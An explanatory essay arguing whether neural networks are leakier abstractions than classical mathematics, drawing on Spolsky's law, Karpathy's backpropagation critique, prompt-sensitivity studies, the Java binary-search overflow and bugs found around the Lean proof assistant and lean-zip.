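# Whether neural networks are leakier abstractions than classical mathematics

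## What it means for an abstraction to leak

In computing, an abstraction is a simplified way to use something complicated without dealing with its inner workings. A programmer can save a file, for example, without thinking about where on the disk it goes. An abstraction leaks when the hidden workings affect the user anyway, so that the user has to understand them. Programmers mostly use the term for networks, databases and programming languages. A smaller argument is about whether the term fits mathematics, and in particular whether neural networks (the technique behind most current AI) leak more or less than classical mathematical tools. A classical mathematical tool is a method that follows from stated definitions and theorems, such as integration or exact multiplication, together with the software that carries it out.

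### Spolsky's law and a counterexample

The software developer Joel Spolsky popularized the idea in *The Law of Leaky Abstractions*, published on Joel on Software in November 2002. His main example is the internet. IP, the basic protocol for moving data, doesn't guarantee that messages will arrive, stay in order or be intact. Another protocol, TCP, runs on top of IP and gives programs what looks like a reliable connection by checking what arrives, resending whatever is missing and putting the pieces back in order. A program using TCP can ignore these problems until a cable is severed, when resending can't help, or an overloaded hub lets only some of the IP packets through, when TCP still works but very slowly. In both cases, the user has to deal with the unreliable connection that TCP was supposed to hide.

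Spolsky drew from cases like this his law that "all non-trivial abstractions, to some degree, are leaky." He thought people still had to learn the layer that a tool hides. The tool usually saves time, but when it leaks, only someone who knows the layer below can fix the problem.

Jeff Atwood, a co-founder of the programmers' site Stack Overflow, gives an example in Coding Horror's *All Abstractions Are Failed Abstractions*. He used a tool that writes database queries automatically to fetch the 48 most recent questions on the site. The tool's query took 827 milliseconds. Fetching only the 48 ID numbers took 260 milliseconds, and fetching one full record by its ID took 3. Making 49 separate requests seems inefficient, but it would take 260 + 48 × 3 = 404 milliseconds, slightly less than half the time of the single request. Both methods return the same data, and to explain why one is faster,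 one has to look beyond the tool's own terms to what the database is doing.

In an earlier Coding Horror post, *Respecting Abstraction*, Atwood had also passed on a counterexample to the law from someone he identifies only as Bram. Bram called the law "overly dogmatic" and pointed to bignum classes, software for whole numbers of any length. A processor multiplies numbers of a fixed size, so bignum software stores a long number as a row of fixed-size pieces and multiplies them piece by piece, carrying as in school long multiplication. The answer is the same however the processor itself multiplies.

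With ordinary machine integers, by contrast, 100 + 101 comes to −55 if the program stores its numbers in signed bytes, as developerdave (2006) pointed out in *The Law of Leaky Abstractions*. A signed byte holds only values from −128 to 127, so 201 wraps around to 201 − 256. Bignum software exists to prevent this.

The counterexample holds for answers but not for speed. One participant in a GitHub discussion of big-integer arithmetic noted that x86_64 processors can multiply two 64-bit numbers into a full 128-bit result, while many other processors can't, so software that relies on that operation for speed can't use it there. Even the answers depend on correct software. In November 2023, users of Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, were investigating a fault that affected large numbers on some machines. According to the Zulip Chat Archive (2023), a test containing a 36-digit number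 failed with an error code and no output on a Mac with an ARM processor, but ran normally with a proposed fix. This looks more like a bug in one piece of software than a problem for Bram's point, though it does show that the point needs the words "if correctly implemented".

### What a neural network is

A neural network is a formula with a very large number of adjustable constants. The input (say, the brightness of each pixel in a photograph) passes through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by constants called weights, adds up the products along with a further constant, and applies a simple function to each total. A common choice for that function is ReLU, which returns its input if positive and zero otherwise; Justin Math's *Intuiting Neural Networks* writes it as f(x) = max(0, x). One layer therefore computes

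$$h = \max(0,\; Wx + b)$$

where x is the list of incoming numbers, W the weights and b the added constants. Without the max, any stack of layers would collapse into a single multiply-and-add step.

A training program sets a neural network's weights automatically. It runs the network on examples, measures the error with a "loss function", works out how much each weight contributed to that error, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. It repeats this many times. The essay *A Surprising Development in the Study of Multi-layer Parameterized Graphical Function Approximators*, whose title uses a deliberately dull name for neural networks, accurately describes this procedure as curve fitting. Fewer than a hundred lines of code can define a network that can learn to recognise objects, but the trained network has millions of weights, which contain whatever it has learned.

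### The claim that mathematics leaks and networks don't

The argument about mathematics comes from *Neural networks as non-leaky mathematical abstraction*, an essay that George3d6 posted on the forum LessWrong. GreaterWrong (2019), an alternative front end to the forum, dates it 19 December 2019.

George3d6's first example is the summation sign, ∑. Using it requires understanding operations, numbers, ranges, limits and series, the very things it was supposed to abstract over. The integral sign is worse, since mastering it takes all of calculus and its foundations. The essay allows one popular exception, the integral transforms of Laplace and Fourier. According to George3d6, computers let people use a function without understanding it, but most mathematical notation dates from before that was possible.

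The contrasting example is the autoencoder, a network for compressing data. One part squeezes each data item down to a few numbers, and another tries to rebuild the item from them. If the rebuilt version is close to the original, the few numbers must be a good summary. This explanation uses no explicit mathematics, though George3d6 concedes that the word "train" hides a heap of it. The user still needs to know about the loss function, the method for working out how much each weight contributed to the error, and the rule for adjusting the weights, but a rough idea of each is enough. George3d6's own sketch of the second of these puts the word "magic" where the calculus would go. A programmer with basic algebra can learn Keras, a software library for building networks, in a few days, and can then change a network's shape or swap its activation function without working at a lower level of abstraction.

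The commenters were not convinced. One had done plenty of integration before learning how to formalise it, and had finished a four-year mathematics degree without meeting most of the formalisms in question. This commenter argued that the formal details rarely leak, and that if integrals count as leaky, it would be surprising if neural networks did not. George3d6 answered that school integrals are trivial cases, and that with an arbitrary function it takes skill to find the integral or even to choose the bounds. That is true but seems to miss the objection, because deciding what to integrate, and over what range, is part of the user's problem whatever the tool. Users of a network similarly have to choose the data and the loss function. A leak would be something like needing a rigorous definition of the integral to trust an ordinary area calculation, and the commenter had hardly ever run into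 that.

Another commenter had tried to get new loss functions working with various networks, mostly without success, and often had to learn what was going on "under the hood". This is one person's experience, but it is directly relevant to the claim that anyone can swap the parts.

George3d6 had a stronger case on summation. A commenter objected that ∑ is "just a for loop", the programmer's instruction to repeat a step a set number of times. This is right for finite sums but, as George3d6 replied, not for infinite ones. An example soon came up in the thread, the equation 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + … = −1/12. One participant noticed that it is true only if the equals sign doesn't have its usual meaning. The notation leaks here because a reader who knows ∑ only as a loop has no way to see that.

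In a separate conversation on Future of Coding, a community for people interested in programming tools, one participant made probably the best case for mathematics. They argued that mathematicians routinely use the "big machines" of algebraic topology without understanding the proofs behind them, because "known theorems are the 'API'" (the published list of operations that one piece of software offers to others). The user has to understand the terms in the theorem's statement but not its proof. Another participant doubted that sums and integrals are abstractions at all, because one has to grasp these concepts to do anything with them. This participant considered a mathematical function a proper abstraction, since hardly anyone who uses one thinks about its definition in terms of sets.

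### The opposite claim

The opposite view is that neural networks are the leakier tool, for reasons that have little to do with how long they take to learn. Exact multiplication has a proof that the method works on every input. A typical trained network has no such proof, its possible inputs are far too many to test one by one, and some failures stay hidden until the network is in use. Its user can't safely ignore how it works inside, as the user of a multiplication routine can, because nobody has specified where the network stops working.

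*Foundations Built for a General Theory of Neural Networks*, a 2019 Quanta Magazine article, describes this kind of leak by comparing neural networks with skyscrapers. Engineers design a skyscraper to carry a certain weight and survive an earthquake of a certain strength, and they expect it to do so. People building neural networks try out different designs and test them to find out what they have built, including where it fails. According to the article, someone has to prove that networks can multiply long before anyone can certify one to drive a car. Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, had also complained of a leak, but in the training method. Hacker News readers were debating his complaint again in November 2025.

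In a preprint discussed by kripken (2026), Olivia Guest, Nancy Abigail Nuñez Hernández and Mark Blokpoel reply to the common remark that nobody understands how language models work. They point out that people do know the structure of these networks, having designed and built them, and also know what the networks are for and which inputs should map to which outputs. kripken accepts this but asks whether it is enough. It probably isn't enough for the question of leaks, because a user could know every weight and every step of the arithmetic and still not know which photographs the network will get wrong.

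### Theorems, algorithms and running programs

Much of the disagreement depends on exactly what someone has proved, and multiplication is a useful example. It is a theorem that long multiplication gives the right product for every pair of whole numbers, including pairs too long for any computer to store. The theorem follows from the rules of arithmetic. Long multiplication is an algorithm, a finite list of unambiguous steps. A program expresses those steps in a programming language, and running it is a physical event in a particular chip.

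The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* describes a finer hierarchy, from the client's intention through specification, algorithm, source code and machine code down to physical execution. Each level sets the standard of correctness for the one beneath it. The abstract levels can be proved correct mathematically, but physical execution can only be tested. The entry also reports a view that abstractions in computing hide details that some lower level must still handle, while a mathematical object gets its meaning entirely from the system that defines it. If that's right, an integral on paper has no lower-level details that could leak, though it acquires some when a computer evaluates it.

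The philosopher James Fetzer (1988), in *Program verification*, argued against trying to prove programs correct, on the grounds that algorithms are logical structures and so open to deductive proof, while programs are causal models of those structures and are not. The computer scientist Lawrence Paulson thinks this argument works only against someone who claims that proof makes testing unnecessary. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, observes that Newton's theorems are also about a mathematical model, and they were accurate enough to land a man on the moon. Programmers likewise reason about a model of their machine in which the compiler makes no mistakes and the hardware does not fail, and someone has to make sure by other means that each of those assumptions holds. Reiner Haehnle avoids the ambiguity by using "program" for the mathematical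 object and "code" for the thing that makes signals in a device.

Paulson's argument seems stronger. Fetzer is right that no proof extends all the way into the hardware, but that limit also applies to a neural network running on the same chip, so it can't by itself make either tool leakier than the other.

The comparison also relies on the terms specification, proof and test. A specification is a precise statement of what a program or network must do, and for which inputs. The specification for multiplication takes one line: given any two whole numbers, return their product. A specification for a network that labels photographs would have to define what makes something a picture of a dog, and people train a network for the job roughly because they lack such a definition. A proof shows that a system meets its specification on every input the specification covers. A test runs the system on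 one input and compares the output with the right answer.

Tests and proofs are lopsided in an important way. Euler conjectured that it takes at least five fifth powers to add up to another fifth power, and a single line of arithmetic, which one of the LessWrong commenters quoted, refutes him:

$$27^5 + 84^5 + 110^5 + 133^5 = 144^5$$

No number of successful cases would have proved the conjecture. Similarly, software that works in many cases can still fail in another. A driver can judge from a short trip how a car will manage on a steep hill, but Paulson compares a computer system to a car that drives beautifully and might explode if exactly 26 leaves blew underneath it.

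### Three meanings of "leak"

George3d6 and the people on the other side are, for the most part, complaining about different things. Their complaints and Spolsky's examples sort into three kinds of leak:

- A *learning leak*: the user has to learn the internals in order to use the tool. This is George3d6's charge against sums and integrals.
- A *behaviour leak*: the tool's stated behaviour fails on some inputs. A signed byte that supposedly adds whole numbers, and makes −55 out of 100 + 101, is an example.
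- A *machine leak*: the physical implementation shows through, in speed, in rounding or in outright faults. TCP on an overloaded hub is one case. Ediger (2022), in *How Effective Abstractions Are Opinionated*, mentions a nastier one, encryption software that gives away secrets through its timing or power use.

Both sides could be right. Someone might learn to use a neural network quickly and still find that it fails on inputs nobody can list in advance. Integration might take a year to learn and then behave exactly as its theorems require.

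Whether something counts as a behaviour leak depends on what the tool's makers stated. Four days after Spolsky's post, Tsai (2002), in *Leaky Abstractions*, objected that an abstraction is an idea, like a specification, and cannot fail. On this view, either the implementation doesn't conform to the abstraction or the user picked the wrong abstraction. The signed byte example partly supports this. The result −55 is a failure if the manual specifies addition of whole numbers, but it is correct if the manual specifies addition that wraps around outside the range from −128 to 127, in which case the programmer should have read the manual. Leaks still exist, because people rely on guarantees that their tools don't meet, but a behaviour leak requires a stated behaviour. Many neural networks come without one, and whether a missing guarantee is itself a leak is a separate question.

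Ediger also disputes Spolsky's law, arguing that some abstractions are watertight in the ways that matter. One of his examples is CompCert, a compiler (a program that translates source code into processor instructions) with a proof that its translation preserves the meaning of the original. The room for error, he writes, has moved into the specifications of the source language and the processor's instructions. If either specification is wrong, the translated program can misbehave even though the proof holds.

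## What users must know to train and use a neural network

How much someone must learn to use a neural network depends on whether they train it or only run it. George3d6's essay is about people who train networks. It treats backpropagation, one part of training, as something the user can leave to "magic", so backpropagation is the obvious place to look for a learning leak.

### Backpropagation

To reduce a network's error, a training program needs to know how much the error would change if each weight went up slightly. The list of all these rates of change is the gradient. One way to find it is to nudge a single weight, run the network again, see what happened to the error, and then do the same for every other weight. A network with a million weights would need a million runs to take one step. Backpropagation gets the whole list from one run forward and one pass back:

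1. Run the network on an example and keep every number it computes along the way.
2. Compare the output with the right answer, and work out how the error would change if the output changed slightly.
3. Go back through the last layer, multiplying by the slope of its activation function (how much the function's output moves when its input moves slightly). Multiplying the result by the number that came in through a weight gives the gradient for that weight.
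4. Multiply by the layer's weights to find how the error depends on the layer before, and repeat step 3 there, until the first layer.

Another piece of software, the optimizer, then uses the gradient to adjust the weights.

Google's *Neural Networks*, an online course, points out that Keras and similar libraries do all this automatically, so programmers needn't do any of the calculations. The same page then teaches three ways it goes wrong: gradients that shrink to almost nothing, gradients that blow up, and units that get stuck at zero. (A unit is one of the totals that a layer computes, together with its activation function.)

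### Karpathy's argument that it leaks

Karpathy's students at Stanford had to write the backward pass by hand, and some complained that software such as TensorFlow already does it. Karpathy replied in a 2016 post, *Yes you should understand backprop*, that people who leave the learning process to the software come to believe they can stack any layers they like and backpropagation will make them work. His examples of where this belief fails included sigmoids, ReLUs and a wrongly clipped error. Hacker News users debated the post again in 2025 in swatson741's thread *Backpropagation is a leaky abstraction*.

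The sigmoid is an S-shaped activation function that was standard before ReLU. Its formula and its slope are

$$\sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}, \qquad \sigma'(x) = \sigma(x)\,(1-\sigma(x)).$$

The value of σ(x) is always between 0 and 1, and a number times one minus itself is largest when the number is ½. So the slope is never more than ¼. Step 3 multiplies by one such slope at every layer, and after ten layers the slopes have scaled the gradient by at most

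$$\left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^{10} = \frac{1}{1{,}048{,}576} \approx 9.5 \times 10^{-7},$$

or about one millionth. The weights also multiply the gradient on its way back, so this figure assumes weights of ordinary size. Much larger weights could offset the shrinking in principle, but they also tend to push sigmoids towards their flat ends. At x = 5 the slope is already down to about 0.0066. A sigmoid in this state is saturated, meaning that it puts out nearly 0 or nearly 1 and passes back almost no gradient.

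*Activation Functions and the Vanishing Gradient*, a chapter from a university course, tests this on a network with ten hidden layers of sigmoids. The gradient in the first layer was 5.4 × 10⁻⁷ times the gradient in the last, close to the calculated value.

ReLU has a slope of 1 for positive inputs, so it doesn't shrink the gradient in this way. For negative inputs its slope is 0, so if a unit's total is negative on every training example, no gradient gets through, its weights stop changing, and it may never recover. Practitioners call such a unit a dead ReLU. The course chapter puts the share of dead units at 10–40% in some networks, especially when the training steps are too large or the starting weights are poor.

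The chapter also contains what looks like an accidental example. It reruns the ten-layer network with ReLU and titles the chart "ReLU: Gradients FLOW". The program finished without an error message, but its printed output shows a gradient of zero in both the first and last layers. The code applies ReLU to the network's final output too, and for the one test input, the total going into that last ReLU must have been zero or negative, so no gradient could pass back.

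Karpathy found the clipped error in someone's public code for Deep Q-Learning, a method that DeepMind developed for training networks to play video games. OpenAI (2017) traced this kind of mistake to a sentence in DeepMind's paper, which recommends clipping the "error term" to between −1 and 1. A programmer can read this in two ways. If they clip the error itself, an error of 5 counts as 1, and so does an error of 6. The cost is then flat for every large error, its slope is zero, and the network learns nothing from its worst mistakes. What DeepMind meant was to clip the slope, which amounts to using the cost function

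$$L(x) = \begin{cases} \tfrac{1}{2}x^2 & \text{if } |x| < 1 \\ |x| - \tfrac{1}{2} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

With this version, the slope at an error of 5 is 1, so the error still moves the weights. OpenAI thought the wrong reading was more natural, and a programmer who never thinks about slopes has no reason to suspect that it is wrong.

### Is backpropagation to blame?

Several people in the 2025 thread thought Karpathy had blamed the wrong thing. nirinor pointed out that backpropagation returns the correct gradient in all of these cases. The gradient really is tiny or zero, and any other exact method would give the same answer. On this view, blaming backpropagation is like blaming long division when someone divides by zero. xpe argued that backpropagation can't leak because it is an algorithm, and only interfaces can leak.

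They seem right about the algorithm, but this doesn't support the claim that training is easy to treat as a black box. A programmer uses a library command that takes a network and some data and returns a trained network. This command is an interface that hides the slopes, among other things. Karpathy later wrote, in 2019, that "neural net training is a leaky abstraction", which avoids the objection.

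jamesblonde raised a different objection, arguing that the students had been right because researchers fix these problems by inventing better optimizers, and a developer just picks the best one. This is partly right. Besides ReLU, the course chapter lists better rules for choosing the starting weights, rescaling between layers, and residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output so that the gradient can bypass the activation function. Someone who copies a modern design gets most of these without having to know why they are there. But froobius replied that some of the faults come from the network's design, so changing the optimizer won't fix them, and that most libraries leave gradient clipping (a cap on very large gradients) off by default.

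Some of this knowledge also went unpublished for years. Another participant, t-vi, quoted a footnote from a 2013 paper by Alex Graves, who admitted that he had clipped gradients in all his previous papers on one type of network but "forgot to mention it anywhere". Anyone trying to reproduce those results from the papers alone would not have known to clip the gradients.

### Training that fails silently

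In *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks* (2019), Karpathy wrote that the situation was "much more dire" than his earlier complaint about backpropagation had suggested, because training "fails silently". Ordinary code often stops with an error when someone passes it a number in place of text or leaves out an argument, but a badly set up network usually trains anyway and works a bit worse.

One of his examples involves flipped images. Programmers often add mirror images of their training pictures to get more data. If the label depends on left and right, they have to flip the label too. If they forget, the network can still do fairly well, because it can learn to detect the mirrored pictures and flip its predictions for them. The programmer sees a decent score and has no obvious reason to look for a bug.

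In another example, a model is supposed to predict each item in a sequence from the items before it, but an off-by-one error also puts the item itself in the input. The code runs, and the model can score very well in training by copying the answer, though it will be useless when the input doesn't contain the answer.

Even specialists often write these bugs. When OpenAI looked at ten popular reimplementations of reinforcement learning algorithms (methods that learn by trial and error), six had subtle bugs that a community member had found and the author had confirmed. OpenAI's own network played the game Seaquest badly because the code for converting the screen to greyscale had the wrong setting for green, which made the fish disappear.

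Ordinary code can also fail without raising an exception, so its contrast with neural networks is a matter of degree. Adding 100 and 101 in a signed byte can give −55, for example, but anyone who suspects an error can work out that the answer should be 201. If a network with a bug gets 91% of its test pictures right, nobody knows whether it would have got 91% or 95% without the bug.

Most of the checks Karpathy recommends compare a network's behavior with a result the programmer can work out in advance. For example, an untrained classifier with ten equally likely categories should start with a loss of −log(1/10), about 2.3, and a different number means something is wrong. He also suggests training on as few as two examples until the error reaches its minimum, which should be easy if the network is working. In another check, the programmer makes the loss depend only on one example's output,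 runs the backward pass, and confirms that only that example's input has a nonzero gradient. If other inputs do too, the code is mixing data from examples it should keep separate. These are good checks, but a programmer has to know roughly how training works to think of them.

### The autoencoder and swapping parts

George3d6's best example is the autoencoder, which supports the argument better than most networks would. An autoencoder reconstructs its own input, so the user can judge the result by comparing the two. George3d6 also argues that learning about autoencoders takes much less time than learning a few dozen other methods for the same job. This is a fair point about the time needed to get started.

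Even so, an autoencoder can fail silently. If a programmer accidentally makes the middle part, which should be narrow, as wide as the input, the network can copy the data across without compressing it. The rebuilt version will still look excellent.

The claim that users can freely swap a network's parts is weaker. George3d6 contrasts networks with the support vector machine, an older kind of classifier. Its users must learn the underlying concepts before they can make useful changes to the "kernel", the component that sets how the method measures similarity. But the essay also invites users to swap a network's activation function, and this can keep part of the network from learning. Changing ReLU to sigmoid in a ten-layer autoencoder takes one word of code, and the library will accept it, but the first layer may then receive about a millionth of the gradient and hardly learn. The commenter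 under the essay whose new loss functions seldom worked probably had problems of this general kind, though the comment doesn't give enough detail to be sure.

For people who train networks, the essay's claim is true only of standard designs on well-behaved data. Karpathy more or less agrees about the standard designs, since he advises "don't be a hero" and recommends copying the simplest network from the most closely related paper. A few days with Keras may well be enough for that. People who change the parts need to understand gradients, and they often get no sign that they have gone wrong. Integration seems less leaky in this respect, because a student can check an integral by differentiating it and seeing whether the original function comes back.

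### Using a network that someone else trained

Most people who use neural networks today never train one. They type requests to a language model or call a trained network from a program. In the 2025 thread, Al-Khwarizmi, who had studied backpropagation in the early 2000s, didn't think this knowledge helped much in using language models, and compared their users to drivers, most of whom know little about engines. tarsinge disagreed, arguing that people who don't know how the models generate text will credit them with abilities they lack. adi_kurian then asked for an example of a prompting technique that someone would be more likely to use if they knew about the internals. It is hard to think of one that requires knowing backpropagation.

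Software libraries don't hide every detail from their users. One of Karpathy's silent failures is to start from a downloaded network but forget to use the "original mean", the average that its makers subtracted from their training data. A programmer who only wants to run the network can make the same mistake, and the network will accept the unadjusted pictures and give worse answers. The user has to know this detail, but could look it up in a minute if the documentation mentions it.

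Prompts are a harder case, because a change that shouldn't affect the answer can alter it. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reviews the earlier evidence, including a 2024 finding by Sclar and colleagues that accuracy could differ by up to 76 percentage points between formats with the same meaning, though that was an extreme case. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) measured average effects on newer models by altering the questions in six multiple-choice tests in ways that left the right answer unchanged. The table gives the loss of accuracy, in percentage points, from the most harmful change of each type, averaged over the tests.

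| Change to the prompt | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 (minimal thinking) | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typos, extra spaces, split or missing words | 6.5 | 9.3 | 9.4 |
| Spaces, quotation marks or new lines around the prompt | 1.9 | 0.8 | 21.6 |
| Added material, such as a persona or an emotional phrase | 1.6 | 4.8 | 14.8 |
| Rewording | 0.4 | 5.7 | 0.0 |

Llama 3.1 8B is a small, older model, and stray characters around the prompt lower its score by more than a fifth of the available marks. The two larger models are mostly unaffected by stray characters, but typos still lower their scores. GPT-5 might have done better with more time to reason, but asking Claude Opus 4.5 to reason step by step reduced its average loss from the worst word-level changes only from 2.8 points to 2.4. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, which may be less sensitive to such changes.

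Averages like those in the rewording row, which look reassuring for two of the three models, can hide changes on individual questions. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, tested 13 models, up to GPT-4.1, with random sampling turned off. On a set of short factual questions, GPT-4.1 got 38.3% right in the original wording and 38.4% when each question was scored by its most common result across several rewordings. Yet the result for the original wording (right, wrong or not attempted) differed from the most common one on 13.9% of the questions, and at least two wordings gave different results on 29.7%. Correct answers lost on some questions had cancelled out correct answers gained on others. Human checkers agreed that the rewordings asked the same thing 92–98% of the time, so changes of meaning could explain some of the flips, but probably not most of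 them. GPT-4.1 was much steadier on school mathematics problems, where the result for the original wording differed from the most common one on 3.1% of questions.

Asking a model the same question again is a poor check on its answer. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) compared rewording a prompt with repeating it, on four models and three tests. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and test, rewording changed whether the answer was correct more often than repeating did. With one small model, Qwen-3 8B, two answers disagreed 6.6% of the time when the wording was the same and 17.2% when it was different. *When Stability Fails* (2026) describes a similar problem in biology, where researchers gave models the same data and asked them to pick out the most important genes. Each prompt produced very stable lists, but two prompts with nearly the same meaning produced different ones. The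 prompts differed slightly in emphasis, so part of the difference may be legitimate. Even so, a user who ran either prompt five times would have been too confident in the list.

Stronger models make fewer of these mistakes but haven't stopped making them. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) used a model to reword questions that other models had answered correctly, and some of the rewordings still led GPT-5 to a wrong answer. The wording of instructions matters too. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (2026) tested 29 models on school mathematics problems, either asking them to answer without showing any working or forcing them to. On average, the models scored 7 to 18 points higher when merely asked, depending on which of four wordings the request used. Presumably some wordings were better at stopping the models from working through the problem first.

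Users can protect themselves a little by trying several wordings. Faghih and colleagues automated this by having each model rephrase the question before answering, and six of seven models gave more correct answers. GPT-3.5's correct answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3%, but its wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2% because it declined to answer far less often. GPT-4.1's correct answers rose by 2.4 percentage points, with hardly any more wrong ones.

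So people who only use trained models can ignore backpropagation, and for them George3d6 was roughly right about the learning leak. Their trouble with wording is closer to a behaviour leak. The hidden workings affect them, but studying those workings wouldn't help much, because nobody can tell from a model's weights which phrasing of a question will fail. With a calculator, by contrast, an extra space either makes no difference or produces an error message.

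## How mathematical software is proved correct and what the proofs leave out

People trust a calculator with sums that nobody has tried on it, because its method has been proved correct. Such a proof can cover infinitely many inputs, as it does for binary search, a standard way to look something up in a sorted list.

Suppose a program has to find a number, the key, in a list sorted in increasing order. It keeps two positions, low and high, which mark the part of the list that could still contain the key, and looks at the number halfway between them. If that number is too small, so is everything before it, and the program moves low to just past the middle. If it is too big, the program moves high to just before the middle. It repeats this until it finds the key or has nothing left to search.

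The proof depends on an invariant, a statement that stays true throughout the search: if the key is anywhere in the list, it is between low and high. This is true at the start, when low and high are the two ends of the list. Each step keeps it true by discarding only numbers that are too small or too big to be the key. Each step also shortens the part that remains, so the search must end. The argument doesn't depend on the list's length or contents, so it covers every sorted list.

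### A correct proof and a broken program

The argument does assume that the middle position lies between low and high. Programmers usually compute it as

$$\text{mid} = (\text{low} + \text{high}) / 2,$$

rounded down, which is right for integers. But Java stores these positions as 32-bit numbers, which go no higher than 2,147,483,647. If low is 1.5 billion and high is 2 billion, the sum should be 3.5 billion. It wraps round to 3,500,000,000 − 2³² = −794,967,296, and half of that is −397,483,648. No list has a position with a negative number, so the program crashes.

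Joshua Bloch, a software engineer at Google, had written this line in Java's standard library. In *Extra, Extra*, Bloch (2006) says the bug went unreported for about nine years, until it broke someone's program. It appears only in lists of about a billion items or more, which were inconceivable in the 1980s. Bloch was shocked to find the same bug in *Programming Pearls*, a 1986 book in which Jon Bentley had proved a binary search correct and then tested it. Bentley wrote that the line sets the middle to the average of the two ends, rounded down. That is true of integers, and the proof was correct for them.

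One of Bloch's repairs was to compute low + (high − low)/2 instead. Since low is never negative and never above high, neither the difference nor the final result can be larger than high, so nothing overflows. A different repair, for C, was faulty. In 2008 a reader pointed out that it still added two signed numbers, and that the C standard leaves the result undefined if the sum overflows. Bloch corrected it and joked that now "we know that the program is correct".

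This is the same kind of behaviour leak as when a signed byte computes 100 + 101 as −55. The programmer thinks in integers, but the machine's numbers behave like integers only within a limited range. A computer-checked proof about 32-bit numbers would have exposed the problem, because proving that mid is the average requires proving that low + high fits into 32 bits. Bentley assumed that it did, and his readers presumably did too.

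### What lean-zip's proofs cover

Lean is both a programming language and a proof assistant, which is software that checks proofs. Ten AI agents used it to write lean-zip, a new version of the compression library zlib, and to prove theorems about it. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a 2026 blog post, reproduces one of the main theorems, which is that if you compress any data smaller than one gigabyte, at any compression level, and decompress the result, you get exactly the original data back. The theorem covers a finite number of possible inputs, but that number has about 2.6 billion digits.

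The theorem doesn't guarantee that the compressed data is smaller than the original. A "compressor" that returned its input unchanged would satisfy it if the decompressor did the same. The theorem also covers only data that lean-zip itself compressed, not files designed to break the decompressor. The agents proved other theorems, including some about the compression format, but every theorem has limits like these, and the only way to find them is to read its statement.

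You don't have to trust the agents to believe the theorem. Lean converts every proof into a fully explicit form and passes it to the proof kernel, a fairly small program that checks each step against the rules of the logic. As long as the kernel is correct, a bad idea elsewhere can waste time but can't get a false theorem accepted.

The kernel is part of the trusted base, which is everything assumed to be correct without proof. When someone runs lean-zip, the trusted base also includes the compiler, the operating system, the chip and Lean's runtime, which is the C++ code that sets aside memory and reads files for every Lean program.

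The blog post describes a weekend attempt to break lean-zip. The tester removed all the theorems and documentation before giving the code to a Claude agent, because an agent that knew the code was verified might give up early. Claude ran 16 fuzzers (programs that test another program with many automatically generated inputs) for about 19 hours and 105,823,818 runs in total. It also wrote 48 files to imitate known attacks on zlib. It found no memory errors in the verified code, but found two bugs outside that code.

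The more serious bug was in the runtime. To store n bytes, the runtime requests 24 + n bytes of memory, using the extra 24 for its own records. If n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the largest number that fits in 64 bits, the sum wraps round to 23. The runtime then sets aside 23 bytes, but the program reads the file into them as if there were room for n, overwriting whatever comes next in memory. A 156-byte ZIP file could trigger this by giving a false size for its contents. This is essentially the same bug as Bloch's, found twenty years later in code that every Lean proof about a running program relies on.

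The other bug was in the part of lean-zip that opens ZIP archives, about which the agents had proved nothing. This code requested as much memory as the size recorded in the file, so a 156-byte file with a recorded size of several exabytes (billions of gigabytes) crashed the program. The ordinary unzip program first compares the recorded size with the real file size.

The clean result for the verified code is impressive, but it is weaker evidence for the theorems than it looks, because Claude's tools mainly checked for crashes and memory errors. Lean prevents most memory errors in ordinary Lean code, even when no one has proved a theorem about it. If the round-trip theorem were false, a file would come back different, and these tools might not detect that.

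An older experiment on compilers is a better test. Csmith generates random C programs. A tester translates each one with several compilers and runs the results, and if two versions behave differently, at least one compiler has made a mistake. *Liveness-Driven Random Program Generation* (2017) reports that this method uncovered hundreds of bugs, including some in every compiler tested. One of those compilers was CompCert, which has a proof that its translation preserves a program's meaning, but its bugs were in parts that the proof didn't cover. According to *A Systematic Impact Study for Fuzzer-Found Compiler Bugs* (2019), intensive fuzzing with Csmith and a second technique had found no bugs in the verified parts.

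The testers were looking for exactly the kind of fault that the theorem rules out, and they found many such faults in compilers without a proof, so the proof seems to deserve much of the credit. But verified compilers such as CompCert optimise programs less and support fewer types of processor than unverified ones.

### When the proof checker is wrong

All of this assumes that the kernel works. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argued that writing proofs is one of the best uses for language models because the checker will reject any nonsense they make up. Kleppmann wrote that the checker is small and itself verified, which makes it "virtually impossible" to sneak a bad proof past it. However, Lean's official kernel is ordinary C++ code without a complete correctness proof, and someone got a bad proof past it within eight months of Kleppmann's claim.

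The proof was about the Collatz conjecture, which is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and multiplying it by three and adding one when it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Mathematicians have tried to settle the conjecture for most of a century. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean proof, produced with AI assistance, that it is false. Lean's kernel accepted the proof, and so did nanoda, a separate checker that Chris Bailey wrote in a different programming language. Lean can list any axioms that a theorem depends on, and for this one it listed none.

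Kumar had found a bug in the kernel, not a disproof of the conjecture. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the proof to a short proof of "False", the statement that is never true in Lean's logic. Anything follows from a contradiction, so a kernel that accepts this proof will accept a proof of any statement. In *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, Brossard (2026) used the bug to prove that 0 = 1.

The fault was in how the kernel checked types. In Lean every expression has a type, such as "whole number" or "list of whole numbers", and much of the kernel's job is to reject expressions of one type where another belongs. Users can define types that contain themselves inside another type, such as a tree whose branches form a list of smaller trees. To handle such a definition, the kernel generates a helper type. But some types have a parameter that doesn't appear in their contents, and the kernel lost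 these parameters when it generated the helper type, so it never checked what the user had put there. This could let through an expression of the wrong type, which a user could then use to build a proof of False.

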